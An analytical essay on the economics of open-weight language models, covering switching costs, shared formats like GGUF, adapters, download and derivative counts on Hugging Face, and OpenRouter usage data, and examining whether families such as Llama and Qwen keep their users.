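The copies could be very close. In November 2023 the Chinese start-up 01.AI released Yi-34B, which did well in rankings of open-weight models. A programmer pointed out on Hugging Face that it had LLaMA's architecture with two tensors (named blocks of weights) renamed. Critics accused 01.AI of hiding its reliance on Meta's work. The company replied that it had trained the weights from scratch and changed the names during its experiments, and it agreed to restore LLaMA's names.

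The names mattered because software finds each block of weights by its name. With Llama's names, Yi could be loaded by tools written for Llama without special code. Yi was still a rival to Llama rather than a derivative, since 01.AI had copied Llama's architecture but not its weights.

Meta set a standard that made it easier for its own users to leave. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) describes successive eras in which Llama and Mistral models were the usual choice before Qwen took over. A developer who moved from Llama to Qwen could generally keep the same inference software. This fits Klemperer's point that compatibility often cancels the advantage of a large installed base.

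Designs have become more varied since then. DeepSeek's later models, for example, compress what they store about earlier text and use only some of their weights at a time. Large developers often help add software support for a new design before they release the model. An unknown developer can't count on getting that support, so it has good reason to copy a design the software already supports. This discourages unusual designs, but it doesn't protect one established family from another.

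### Shared software and file formats

Models are interchangeable largely because of three open-source projects. Hugging Face's Transformers library contains working definitions of most open-weight architectures. vLLM runs models on servers for many users at once, and llama.cpp runs them on ordinary computers.

The program llama.cpp is named after Meta's LLaMA, but it now also runs models from most of Meta's rivals. Willison (2026), in *ggml.ai joins Hugging Face to ensure the long-term progress of Local AI*, writes that Georgi Gerganov released it in March 2023 to run a compressed model on a MacBook. Willison immediately used it to run LLaMA, whose weights had just leaked. *llama.cpp Joins Hugging Face* (Intelligibberish, 2026) reports that Ollama, LM Studio, GPT4All and dozens of other programs rely on it.

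The GGUF file format has become the standard for sharing quantised models. One file holds the compressed weights, the tokenizer and the settings needed to run the model, so changing models can be as simple as downloading another file. Users don't depend on the model's developer to make these files. Hugging Face (2026) reports that independent developers' share of downloads rose from 17% before 2022 to 39% in 2025, and that they concentrated on compressing, adapting and redistributing other people's models. These conversions are so routine that Lambert and Brand exclude them when counting derivatives.

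GGUF ties people more closely to llama.cpp than to any model, so it matters who controls llama.cpp. Gerganov's team joined Hugging Face in February 2026. Hugging Face's *GGML and llama.cpp join HF* (2026) called llama.cpp the basic building block for running models locally and Transformers the one for defining them. In September, Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion. Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, promised that the site would keep supporting every model builder and chips from other makers.

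Nvidia publishes its own models and might favour them, but it has more to gain from tying people to its chips. Programmers could respond by continuing the open-source code elsewhere, but they would find it much harder to replace a site that hosts more than 3 million models. Any lock-in here would probably benefit the platform's owner more than Meta or Alibaba.

Faults in shared software also make switching harder. In a March 2026 comment that Willison quoted, Gerganov explained why it was difficult to find local models that worked well with coding agents. He said that different groups make the components between the user's request and the model's answer, and that whatever people observe is probably "still broken in some subtle way". A new model can therefore seem worse than it is until someone finds the bugs. Older models have an advantage because people have already fixed many of the bugs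 that affected them.

### Tokenizers and chat templates

A *tokenizer* splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. A model's weights are trained for one set of tokens, so a user can't keep the old tokenizer with a new model. The same document may then split into more or fewer tokens, which changes the cost of processing it and how much text fits in the model's context window. Tokenizers can also change within a family. Llama 2 had a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, and Llama 3 had about 128,000.

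A *chat template* is the arrangement of markers that separates instructions, the user's messages and the model's answers. A model given the wrong template usually still answers, but less well, so the mistake is easy to miss. Developers now generally store the template with the model, and inference software applies it automatically.

Many servers for open-weight models also accept requests in the format that OpenAI designed for its own paid service. An application sends ordinary messages and the server converts them for whichever model it is running, which makes open models easy to swap. The format works less well when a model has to operate other software, because model families differ in how they write the commands for doing so.

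### Adapters and Stable Diffusion 1.5

An *adapter* is a small set of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour without altering the original file. The most common method, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, replaces a block of weights W with W + BA, where B and A are thin matrices. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns and the adapter has rank 16, B and A together contain about 131,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W.

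The adapter stores only the correction, BA, which is useless without the right W. The software can't add BA to a new model's blocks if their dimensions are different. If the dimensions match, it can, but the result will probably be poor because the new model represents information differently from the original. But an adapter made for one fine-tuned version of a base model often works on another, because their weights have usually changed so little.

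Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image model from October 2022, is the best-known case. Hobbyists made adapters for it that reproduced particular characters, objects and drawing styles. Most of these adapters also worked with fine-tuned versions of the model, so there was an indirect network effect in which new adapters and new versions made each other more useful.

People had to make new adapters for the successors to Stable Diffusion 1.5. Version 1.5 represents each token of the user's request with 768 numbers, version 2 with 1,024 and the later SDXL with 2,048. Version 1.5 adapters that alter the layers connected to those numbers therefore don't fit the newer models.

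Many users rejected version 2 and stayed with 1.5, but adapters can't be the only reason. Version 2 came out a month after 1.5, before the collection of adapters had grown large. Stability AI had filtered the training images more heavily and changed how the model interpreted text, so requests that named an artist often stopped working. SDXL, released in July 2023, was a clearer improvement and soon had its own adapters. People with cheap graphics cards still had reason to keep 1.5, which needs less memory.

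Adapters tie people to one version of a model, and they are as incompatible with the developer's next version as with a rival's model. Stability AI therefore had to compete with an old free model that its own users had improved. So early users' adapters do little to help a developer that plans, as in Blackburn's theory, to tighten its terms later.

### Prompts, hardware and staff

Any language model can process a prompt written for another, but people adjust prompts by trial and error to suit one model. An instruction that stops one model from rambling may make another's answers too short. Fine-tuning settings, such as how strongly each example changes the weights, also have to be tested again for a new model. People who have worked with a family's earlier models have a better starting point for its newer ones, which gives the family a small advantage.

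Engineers also adapt a model's calculations to particular chips, so that it runs faster and uses less memory. According to Hugging Face, most models are optimised for Nvidia's chips, support for AMD's is growing, and Chinese developers are releasing models with explicit support for Chinese chips. A firm with Nvidia hardware can usually choose among many model families, but only a few models may run well on less common chips. This limits the choice of firms that use those chips, even though no model developer has locked them in.

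Staff can take most of their general skills, such as writing tests or operating a server, to another model. Their detailed knowledge of where the old model fails doesn't transfer, but it would soon have gone out of date anyway, since the next version fails in different places.

### A firm that changes families

A hypothetical firm answers customer complaints with an 8-billion-weight Llama model. The firm has an adapter trained on 20,000 past complaints and replies, averaging 1,000 tokens each, and a suite of 500 tests. It is thinking of moving to a Qwen model of the same size.

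A company that switches to another model family keeps its training examples, its tests and probably its server software. It loses the adapter, the compressed copy of the model and some of the work on its prompts. It must also recheck any safety filters it set up around the old model. If Llama generated some of the training examples, Meta's naming rule may still apply to the new model.

Replacing the adapter is cheap. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight for each token. Three passes through the examples total 60 million tokens, which require about 2.9 × 10¹⁸ operations. A chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second would finish in two hours. If the chip rents for $3 an hour, one run costs $6, and 20 runs to find good settings cost $120.

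The engineers' time costs far more. Suppose two of them spend three weeks on the move, at $4,000 each per week. The move then costs $24,120 in total. Upgrading to the next Llama model might take them two weeks and cost $16,120, because they would have fewer surprises. Staying with Llama would therefore save the firm only $8,000. A firm without a test suite would pay more in both cases, since people would have to judge the new model's answers by hand.

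Whether $8,000 is a lot depends on how much the firm uses the model. If Qwen would cut its running costs by 20% more than the new Llama would, a firm that spends $100,000 a month would recover the difference in 12 days. A firm that spends $5,000 a month would need eight months, by which time both models might be obsolete. In *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) explain the pace of switching in the same way, saying that high-volume buyers recover the cost of integration within weeks, while low-volume buyers may never recover it.

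A developer that hopes to profit from tolerated copying has a problem, because its largest potential customers have the most to gain from leaving its model family and can most easily afford to switch. Small users who have customised a model are more likely to stay, but they pay little or nothing.

### How often users switch

The best data on switching come from OpenRouter, a marketplace that sells access to hundreds of models through a single interface. A buyer there can change models by editing one string of text. Zhang and colleagues followed 358 model versions between February 2024 and October 2026. The median leading version lost half its share of revenue within 12 weeks of its launch period. Newer models from other developers accounted for about four-fifths of the share that leading versions lost over the first year.

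Zhang and colleagues estimated that buyers take five and a half weeks to make half of their adjustment to a new model. They also tested whether buyers treat one developer's models as closer substitutes for each other than for rivals' models, perhaps because they have built their software around that developer. On a scale from 0 (no closer) to 1 (interchangeable only with each other), the estimate was 0.21, with a margin of error from 0.03 to 0.39. Buyers seem slightly attached to a developer, but the estimate doesn't separate switching costs from a simple preference for that developer's style.

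Other research appears to contradict the finding about rivals. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, found that new models in Anthropic's Sonnet series mainly took demand from earlier Sonnets. Some other successful models, such as Google's Gemini Flash 2.0, at first took little demand from any other model. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us* makes the broader claim that demand for a new model rarely comes from users of other developers' models.

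Market growth can explain much of the conflict. Zhang and colleagues found that, among leading versions still on sale after a year, the median version had lost 91% of its share of tokens, but its revenue was only 8% lower because spending on the platform had grown about twelvefold. In a market growing that fast, a rival can take most of the share without persuading many people to abandon what they already use. Zhang and colleagues also found that older models lost share within individual applications, so new customers aren't the whole explanation. But those applications may have given new tasks to new models and kept old models for old tasks.

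Large companies show a similar pattern. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) is one of the few sources on them, since OpenRouter's customers are mostly application developers who want the freedom to switch. It cites figures in which only 11% of enterprise teams changed provider in a year, while 66% upgraded to a newer model from a provider they already had. Yet Anthropic's share of enterprise spending on language models rose from 24% in 2024 to 40% in 2025. Companies tended to add developers instead of replacing them. Most of this spending goes to closed models, where contracts and security reviews make switching harder than it is for someone who downloads a file.

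Demirer and colleagues found that the share of firms using more than one model rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to 50% in mid-2025, but most of these firms still gave over 90% of their work to a single model. They interpret this as experimentation. The pattern suggests that many firms can afford to test an alternative, but that most of them don't find a reason to move much of their work.

People often don't switch models just because another is cheaper. Demirer and colleagues estimated that open-weight models cost 87% less than closed ones with similar test scores, but open-weight models handled only about a quarter of OpenRouter's traffic in December 2025. Buyers may value qualities the tests don't measure, or they may distrust the cheaper models. Prices also varied widely between companies hosting the same open-weight model. Switching hosts doesn't change the weights, tokenizer or prompts,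 so either buyers care about differences in service, such as speed, or they don't shop around much. A failure to shop around may also explain some of what looks like loyalty to a model.

All these figures leave out people who run models on their own computers. Lisk (2026), in *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, chose that marketplace partly because it has relatively low technical obstacles to switching. Its data would not include someone who runs an old model locally and has many adapters for it.

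### Users who stay with the first model that works

*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) found that some groups of early users on OpenRouter were unusually loyal. The study grouped users by the month they started using a model and counted how many were active in later months. Most groups shrank quickly, but about 40% of the people who started using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June, were still using it in the fifth month.

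They call this the "glass slipper" effect, after Cinderella. On their account, some users have a task that no existing model can do well enough. When a new model can do it, those users build their systems around that model and have little reason to look further. Users who arrive later have several adequate models to choose from, and they leave more readily.

The retention figures fit this account but don't establish it. Aubakirova and colleagues couldn't see the text of requests, so they couldn't check whether the loyal users had a previously unsolved task. They also counted anyone who came back to the model as retained, including people who had moved most of their work to another model. Even in these unusually loyal groups, about 60% of users had left by the fifth month.

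There is little sign that open-weight models lock in users by being the first to solve a task. Every group of users that started with Meta's Llama 4 Maverick left quickly, and DeepSeek's models had no stable group of early users despite their popularity. Aubakirova and colleagues describe "low switching friction" among open-weight models, because newcomers could win substantial traffic within weeks. If being first does create lock-in, a developer gets it by having the most capable model at the right moment, and releasing weights for free does not substitute for that.

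Some groups of DeepSeek users shrank and then grew again as people returned. Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that the returning users had tried the alternatives and found DeepSeek a better fit. These users switched twice, so they probably stay more because they prefer DeepSeek than because switching is hard.

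## How long leading model families have kept their users

OpenRouter's figures leave out people who download weights and run them privately. The best public record of what these people do is Lambert and Brand's count of Hugging Face downloads and derivatives in *The ATOM Report*. By that count, three model families have led within a little over two years, but people have kept downloading the older models for much longer than they have kept building new models from them.

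### What the counts include

Lambert and Brand track about 1,500 language models released since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. They leave out image generators and embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that software can search them. They count any request for a model's files as a download, whether from a person or a program. A company that fetches a model once and serves a million customers with it adds one download, while an automatic software test that fetches it every hour adds 24 a day. They don't count downloads from other sites, such as Alibaba's ModelScope.

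The count of derivatives relies on a label that links a model's page on Hugging Face to its base model. It includes only derivatives with more than five downloads and excludes mere conversions to another file format. It can't include models that companies fine-tune and keep private, which may matter most to a developer hoping for paying customers. Some junk can also get through the filter. An apparent surge in Qwen derivatives in June 2024 was mostly spam.

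Lambert and Brand removed abnormal spikes from the download data up to July 2025 but not from later months, so some of the growth since then may be artificial. Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads at almost exactly that time. But their lead had reached 428 million downloads by March 2026, which is probably too large for the change in method to explain.

### Three leaders in little more than two years

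| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Europe's share of new derivatives (mostly Mistral) | 58% (January 2024) | 4% (February 2026) |
| Meta's share of new derivatives | 44% (August 2024) | 11% (February 2026) |
| Qwen's share of new derivatives | 1% (January 2024) | 69% (February 2026) |
| Meta's share of open-model tokens on OpenRouter | 37.4% (January 2025) | 0% (August 2025) |
| DeepSeek's share of open-model tokens on OpenRouter | 75.6% (June 2025) | 31.1% (January 2026) |

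Meta's share of new derivatives fell to a quarter of its peak in 18 months, an implied half-life of nine months. Europe's share had a half-life of about six and a half months. Mistral had released its early models under Apache 2.0, so permissive terms didn't protect its lead.

The nine-month half-life depends heavily on the starting point, August 2024, which was Meta's best month. Measuring from November 2023, when Meta's share was 25%, gives a half-life of nearly two years. Lambert and Brand also describe Meta's share as stable at about a tenth from May 2025 onwards, so the decline must have happened almost entirely before then, with the share halving roughly every four and a half months.

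Qwen's 69% share in February may also be unusually high, because Alibaba released Qwen3.5 that month. Lambert and Brand put Qwen's share at usually 40% or more, and growing slowly, over about ten months to March 2026. Chinese developers together had 70% in February, so almost nobody was building on the other Chinese families, even the well-known ones.

These shares measure which models people choose for new work. A firm that fine-tuned Llama in 2024 adds nothing to the 2026 figures, whether it still runs the result every day or has scrapped it.

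The OpenRouter shares measure current use, and they changed even faster. Meta's share is listed as zero because OpenRouter supplied data only on the ten most used open models, and no Llama model was among them that month. Llama may still have had many users there, but they can't have been a large part of the market. DeepSeek took much of Meta's share, then lost more than half of its own share in seven months. By January 2026, Xiaomi had 27.2% with a model it had released the month before.

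### Old models that people still download

Llama was still downloaded in large numbers as its share collapsed. Its cumulative total rose from 323.7 million in September 2025 to 476.0 million in March 2026, or about 25 million a month, compared with an average of about 15 million over the previous 22 months. Lambert and Brand describe Llama's adoption as having levelled off, and the missing filter may account for some of the increase, but their figures don't show people abandoning it. Qwen's total grew much faster over the same period, from 325.4 million to 942.1 million.

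More recent figures, from The Stochastic Parrot's *Open Weights, Counted* (2026), show the same contrast. AI models wrote the article from a daily record of Hugging Face's download counts, so its figures need checking against a better source. It counts downloads of any copy or derivative toward the developer of the original base model. Qwen's share of language-model downloads rose from 7% in July 2024 to 29% in September 2025 and 51% in September 2026, while Meta's fell to 4.6%. Between September 2025 and September 2026, Meta's monthly downloads fell only 19%, from 50.7 million to 40.8 million, because total downloads grew 2.8-fold.

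At that rate, Meta's downloads would take more than three years to halve, but its share of downloads fell by about 70% in a single year. A developer concerned with its rank among model families would look at its share, while one hoping to sell to existing users would care more about the number of downloads.

Some people also still choose older families for new projects. Llama and Google's Gemma each still accounted for about a tenth of new derivatives in the year to early 2026, although Lambert and Brand note that both families had few new releases. Because these derivatives are new, old systems that nobody has replaced can't explain them. People may choose these families partly because the tools are familiar or because they want to compare results with earlier research.

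Hugging Face's Summer 2026 report seems at first to show that models keep their users much longer. No model from 2026 was among the site's 25 most downloaded, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), and Hugging Face dated 13 of the 25 to 2022. Some of the 13 are probably older, because the site did not record creation dates before that year.

But most of these downloads are weak evidence of what people prefer. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) attribute the high counts for models from before 2023 to outdated software that keeps downloading them without really using them. For example, vLLM's automatic tests download OPT-125M, a small model that Meta released in 2022. To reduce this problem, they count a download only if the model is less than a year old. That filter suits their purpose, but it also excludes everyone who has stayed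 with a model for more than a year, and those users matter most for entrenchment.

The list also covers every kind of model on the site. Models with fewer than a billion weights account for 83% of all downloads where the size is known, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, a Chinese news account of the Summer report. Many of the most popular small models are embedding models. Users may be slow to replace these, since a company that changes its embedding model has to reprocess its whole document collection, but that would be evidence about search software rather than about Llama or Qwen.

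### Concentration and the people who repackage models

A small share of models receives nearly all the downloads. According to the same account of the Summer report, 1.5% of repositories had 99.2% of downloads, while 85.6% of models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads. Hugging Face's Spring 2026 report said the top 200 models had 49.6% of downloads. This appears to misread Longpre and colleagues, who give the same percentage for 2,875 models, each of which was in the top 200 in at least one of the weeks they sampled.

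A market can be concentrated without its leaders being entrenched, because a different handful of models could lead every year. Longpre and colleagues tracked concentration from June 2020 to August 2025, using Hugging Face's internal records. One of their measures was the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares. The index is 1 if a single developer has the whole market and 0.1 if ten developers have equal shares.

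Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40% to 60% of downloads. Their share then shrank as thousands of hobbyists began adapting Stable Diffusion, and the concentration index fell sharply. It started to rise again in 2025 because of DeepSeek and Qwen. Longpre and colleagues suggest that a new kind of model breaks up the market and that the leaders of the next wave then consolidate it. If so, a model family can keep its users when slightly better models of the same kind appear, but still lose them when a different kind arrives.

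The preprint of *Economies of Open Intelligence* described this as a shift in "economic power". The version under review at a journal uses the more cautious phrase "download-based concentration", which is better because a developer may earn nothing from the people who download its weights and have no influence over them.

Many of those people don't get the weights from the developer. Three groups that convert models for easier use, lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community, accounted for more than 22% of downloads of models created in the year to August 2025. Lmstudio-community had 16.4%, while Qwen's own account had 4.6%. The Stochastic Parrot found that 38% of Qwen's downloads in September 2026 were of copies on other people's accounts. The figure was 70% for Mistral and 8% for OpenAI.

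A user who gets each new model from the same repackager may be more loyal to the repackager than to Alibaba. If a popular program for running models started recommending Gemma instead of Qwen, many of its users might switch model families without noticing.

### Why the totals disagree

In August 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Alibaba said its open-weight models had been downloaded more than 3 billion times in six months. Hugging Face's download figures for 2026 up to then were 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta. Lambert and Brand counted 153.6 million Qwen downloads in February 2026. At that rate, the six-month total would be only about 0.9 billion.

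Other people's copies probably explain most of the gap. The Stochastic Parrot's percentages imply that Qwen had about 450 million downloads in September 2026, including copies and derivatives. Six months at that rate would give 2.7 billion. Alibaba may also have counted its image and speech models, or downloads from other sites. Alibaba's figure is therefore plausible, but it isn't a count of users or comparable with Lambert and Brand's figure.

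Counts of Llama downloads differ, possibly for the same reason. Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025) reported more than 500 million downloads in 2025 for Llama 3.1 and 3.2 alone, which is more than Lambert and Brand's total for every Llama model up to March 2026.

Estimates of China's share of downloads vary even more. The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* gave 44.2%, citing a project by Longpre and colleagues, whose own paper gives 17.1%.

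| Source | China's share | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | 17.1% | Models created in the year to August 2025, with each user counted once a day and credit going to whoever uploaded the file |
| Hugging Face, Spring 2026 | 41% | Downloads over the past year |
| The Decoder | 44.2% | Popular new models |
| Lambert and Brand | 56% | Cumulative downloads of about 1,500 language models, up to March 2026 |

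Much of the difference comes from how each source treats repackagers. In calculating their 17.1% figure, Longpre and colleagues attribute a Qwen model converted by lmstudio-community to an international online group rather than to China. Repeated downloads also contribute to the difference. The Decoder's table shows 2.7 billion downloads for China alone, whereas Longpre and colleagues, after removing repeats, found only 2.2 billion for the whole site over five years.

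Qwen had 113,000 derivatives in the Spring report, or more than 200,000 counting every model with a Qwen label. Constellation Research quoted 151,448 from the Summer report, about 4.7 times Llama's total. The number was above 170,000 in the Fall report, which Hugging Face published on 30 November, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026). Alibaba reported more than 300,000 in August, presumably using a broader definition.

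Qwen's lead over Meta also depends on the type of derivative counted. A Hugging Face table lists 134,553 Qwen derivatives, but 94,320 of them are adapters, which can cost a few dollars each to train. Only 28,908 are fully fine-tuned models, which take more work to make. That is more than Meta's 21,056 but fewer than the 32,433 for Google, whose total covers 350 different base models. Qwen has about seven times as many adapters as Meta but only 1.4 times as many fully fine-tuned models.

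### Whether Qwen's lead is entrenched

*8 plots that explain the state of open models*, published in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects at the start of 2026, said that overtaking Qwen that year "looks impossible overall". The forecast has held up, but Llama was also well ahead in total downloads in early 2025, and Qwen passed it that September.

Qwen doesn't lead in every part of the market. It had 44% of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked among models with fewer than 10 billion weights, but DeepSeek had 47% among those with more than 250 billion. 龙 reported in *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国* that the six most used models on OpenRouter in mid-2026 came from Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Zhipu. People who started with a small Qwen model evidently don't feel bound to choose Qwen when they need a large one.

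New developers can also find users quickly. Lambert and Brand compare a model's downloads with those of the tenth most downloaded model of similar size at the same age. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had 19 times as many downloads a week after its release and 20 times as many after six months. By spring 2026, OpenAI's handful of open-weight models had more monthly downloads than everything Mistral had ever released. Qwen's large installed base did not prevent OpenAI from gaining users quickly, though a start-up might not do as well because OpenAI was already famous.

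The case for entrenchment is stronger for small models, where Qwen has kept its lead through several generations. But Alibaba has released new models often and in many sizes. According to the Spring report, interest in an open model lasts about six weeks on average, and organisations that stop improving their models tend to lose share quickly. Alibaba hasn't stopped, so nobody knows how many users would stay if it did. The evidence so far fits a lead that depends on new releases at least as well as one that would last without them.

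Some American developers now build on Chinese models too. According to 华尔街见闻, most American open-weight models with more than 100 billion weights released in the first seven months of 2026 were fine-tuned, compressed or converted versions of Chinese ones. This could make Chinese families harder to displace if the developers keep the same base for their next models. But they can choose a different base each time, and many of these releases only adapted a model to particular chips.

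Meta returned to open-weight models with Muse Glimmer, which has 30 billion weights and an Apache 2.0 licence, making it similar in both respects to the 27-billion-weight version of Qwen3.8. 凤凰网 reported that it had 1.25 million downloads by late November, about half as many as Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning. These totals don't show whether Muse Glimmer's users had come from Qwen, had stayed with Meta since Llama or were new to open-weight models.

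Hugging Face could help show whether switching costs or a network effect keeps developers using Qwen. Its internal records let Longpre and colleagues count each user only once a day, so it should be able to follow the same accounts over time. If a rival of the same size and with similar terms clearly outperformed Qwen in tests, Hugging Face could compare the choices of people publishing their first derivative with those of people who had published Qwen derivatives before. If both groups moved to the rival as fast as developers moved away from Meta's models in late 2024, Qwen's share of new derivatives would halve within about five months.

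Even that would cover only public work. To learn which models are still running, researchers would need usage figures by model version from cloud companies and surveys of firms that run their own servers. Such data would count a bank that downloaded Llama 3.1 once in 2024 and has used it every day since as a current user, but Hugging Face's records would show only the single download in 2024.

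## Who gains and who loses in competition

A model family that quickly loses its users can still change who earns money from AI, because others can still run, sell and build on its weights. Closed rivals must then offer something users can't get from free weights, and companies that have never trained a model can profit from serving one.

### Closed rivals and smaller developers

A closed developer can charge the most for work that no open-weight model can do yet, so its income depends partly on how soon open models catch up. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured an open-weight model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on an index of test results. On 3 December 2026, the lag was 93 days for the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and 177 days for the best American one, Amazon's Ergo. Kimi's lag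 was 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November, and it grows every day until a better open model appears.

Other estimates are slightly longer. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) gives 4.4 months, based on how long a task each model can complete. Public tests may understate the lag. *How far behind are open models?*, an undated analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Raschka also points out that closed developers may reach a given score long before they release a model.

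A closed developer therefore has a few months, perhaps most of a year, before a free model can do the same work as its own. According to Interconnects AI, the cost of a task falls sharply once an open model can do it, but the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. Free weights reduce what closed developers can earn from older capabilities and make them depend more on new ones. This hurts a developer that has stopped improving far more than one with the best models.

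Smaller developers gain if they adapt models and lose if they sell general-purpose ones. In October 2026, the American start-up Reflection and France's Mistral announced test scores for new open-weight models. Meta then published the weights of a more capable model before either had released theirs (Lambert, 2026, *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*). Meta can fund such a release with advertising revenue. A start-up that hoped to win customers with the best American open-weight model would need another selling point.

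### Hosts and Moonshot's 30%

Companies that host open-weight models get their main product for free, but have to buy or rent the chips. This can suit a developer that is short of chips. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because it didn't have enough computing capacity, according to Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Once it released the weights, other companies could serve the customers it couldn't.

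More than ten companies soon offered K3, and several ran it on their own chips, according to 腾讯科技's *Kimi向微软、亚马逊、谷歌要30%分成，开源模型开始"海外收租"了*. K3's licence requires a separate agreement from any host whose revenue, including that of its affiliates, has exceeded $20 million over 12 months. Moonshot can use these agreements to claim part of the hosts' income from K3. In August 2026, it was negotiating with Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of what they earned from the model, and some smaller cloud companies had already signed similar deals.

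Moonshot charges about $15 per million output tokens for K3. A host charging the same price would owe Moonshot up to $4.50 of that and, at that maximum, would lose money if its own costs exceeded 70% of its sales. A large cloud company can refuse such terms and offer a permissively licensed model instead, so Moonshot's bargaining power depends on how much customers want K3 in particular. The two sides also have to agree on how to audit usage. 字母榜's *Kimi也要"入关"了？* (2026) described the talks as at an early stage, with that question unresolved.

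Together AI and Modal charged about the same as Moonshot, and DigitalOcean only slightly less, although their costs presumably differ. In theory, competition among hosts should push prices down towards the cost of running the model. 腾讯科技 found no evidence that Moonshot had set a common price. The hosts may have been short of chips too, or they may have copied the official price while demand was high.

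According to 钛媒体's *免费的代价*, there is a wider shift among Chinese developers towards using open licences to charge for their models. Such licensing is much closer to the piracy models than a fully permissive release, because large companies pay while everyone else copies for free.

### Alibaba's cloud and the chip makers

Alibaba owns both the Qwen models and a cloud business, so it can give Qwen away and earn money when customers run it on Alibaba's servers. But a permissive licence also lets customers run Qwen on Amazon's servers or their own, so Alibaba still has to compete with other hosts for that business. Download counts don't measure how many customers choose Alibaba.

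Chip makers can benefit whoever wins that contest, because every host needs chips. The State of AI observes that thousands of companies running their own models would buy considerably more chips than five companies selling access to closed ones. This is partly because a firm that reserves a chip for its own model may leave it idle at night, while a large host can use it for other customers' work. Open weights could therefore raise chip sales even if people used AI no more than before.

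Chip makers also adapt other developers' models to their own hardware. Nvidia, for example, has published a version of DeepSeek-R1 in a 4-bit format that suits its Blackwell chips, and AMD has published one in a different 4-bit format for its own chips. Each company gets to demonstrate its hardware without paying to train a model, and DeepSeek gains users but no obvious income.

Chip makers find it hard to keep a popular model exclusive to their hardware, because its developer usually wants it to run everywhere. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) lists optimisations for chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia. It reports that individual calculations ran up to 3.95 times as fast on Nvidia and AMD chips, but the model as a whole ran only 3% faster on AMD's MI350. The overall speedup matters more to customers choosing between chips.

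### When openness helps a developer keep a customer

In *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) ask how open a developer should be if customers may later switch to a rival. In their economic model, an incumbent developer first sets its fee and its openness, η, which covers weights, documentation, tools and licence terms. A customer then adapts the incumbent's AI model for an application and chooses a target quality, Q. In the second period, a rival arrives with an equally capable AI model at a low fee, and the customer stays or switches.

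The customer's initial cost of adapting the incumbent's AI model is cQ²/(1 + η), where c is a constant, so openness encourages use. But the customer can reuse the incumbent's public tools with the rival's AI model, which reduces the cost of switching by the same factor, 1 + η. Experience favours staying because it reduces the later cost of adapting the incumbent's AI model by a factor of 1 + kQ, where k measures how much the customer learns from use. When both developers offer the same terms in the second period, the customer stays with the incumbent if kQ is at least η.

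These figures come from applying the paper's formulas to one of its examples, where the first-period fee is either 2.5 or 0.5 and full openness is 1.5.

| Learning (k) | Incumbent's first fee | Openness | Customer's later choice | Incumbent's total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2.5 | 1.50 | Switches | 7.8 |
| 0.20 | 2.5 | 0.33 | Stays | 7.9 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.29 | Stays | 9.0 |

When customers learn little, the incumbent would have to restrict openness severely to keep them, so it does better to open fully, charge the high fee while it can, and let them leave. At k = 0.20, keeping the customer is just worthwhile, and the incumbent restricts openness to do so. At k = 0.25, it cuts its fee instead, so that the customer uses its AI model heavily and gains enough experience to stay even though the model is much more open.

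A law requiring full openness would change nothing in the first case and help in the second. In the third, the incumbent would lose the customer anyway, so it would have no reason to offer a low fee at the start. Xu and colleagues call this an "openness trap" when the loss from the higher fee exceeds the gain from easier switching. In this example, the trap exists only if k is between about 0.257 and 0.267, the highest value the analysis covers. The trap is possible, but it seems a weak argument against openness rules in general.

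The trap depends on experience with one model family being of little use with another. When Xu and colleagues let part of that experience carry over, the incumbent found it harder to keep the customer, and the trap could disappear. Changing model families is fairly easy, which suggests that k is low. At a low k, the developer opens fully and doesn't keep the customer.

The high fee in that case is less realistic. In the economic model, the customer has to pay the incumbent even when openness is complete, because nobody else supplies the AI model in the first period. With downloadable weights, the customer could use another host or run the files itself.

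### When a regulator rewards openness

*A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) examines a developer that faces a regulator instead of a rival. The regulator first announces how open a model must be to count as open source and the penalty for models that fall short. The developer and a specialist firm then agree on how to divide revenue. Next, the developer chooses a level of openness between 0 and 1, and finally the specialist decides how much to spend improving the model.

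Greater openness makes the specialist's improvements cheaper and moves hosting costs to the specialist. But it replaces the developer's share of revenue with a smaller benefit to its reputation. In general, the better the model already is, the more the developer prefers to keep it closed.

Suppose the regulator requires an openness of 0.5, the reputational benefit is worth 10% of revenue, and the developer gets all the revenue it can still charge for. In the paper's equations, if the developer opens a weak model with a performance of 0.1, the specialist raises its performance to 0.22. The developer then earns 0.072 and the specialist 0.080, compared with 0.047 and 0.049 without regulation.

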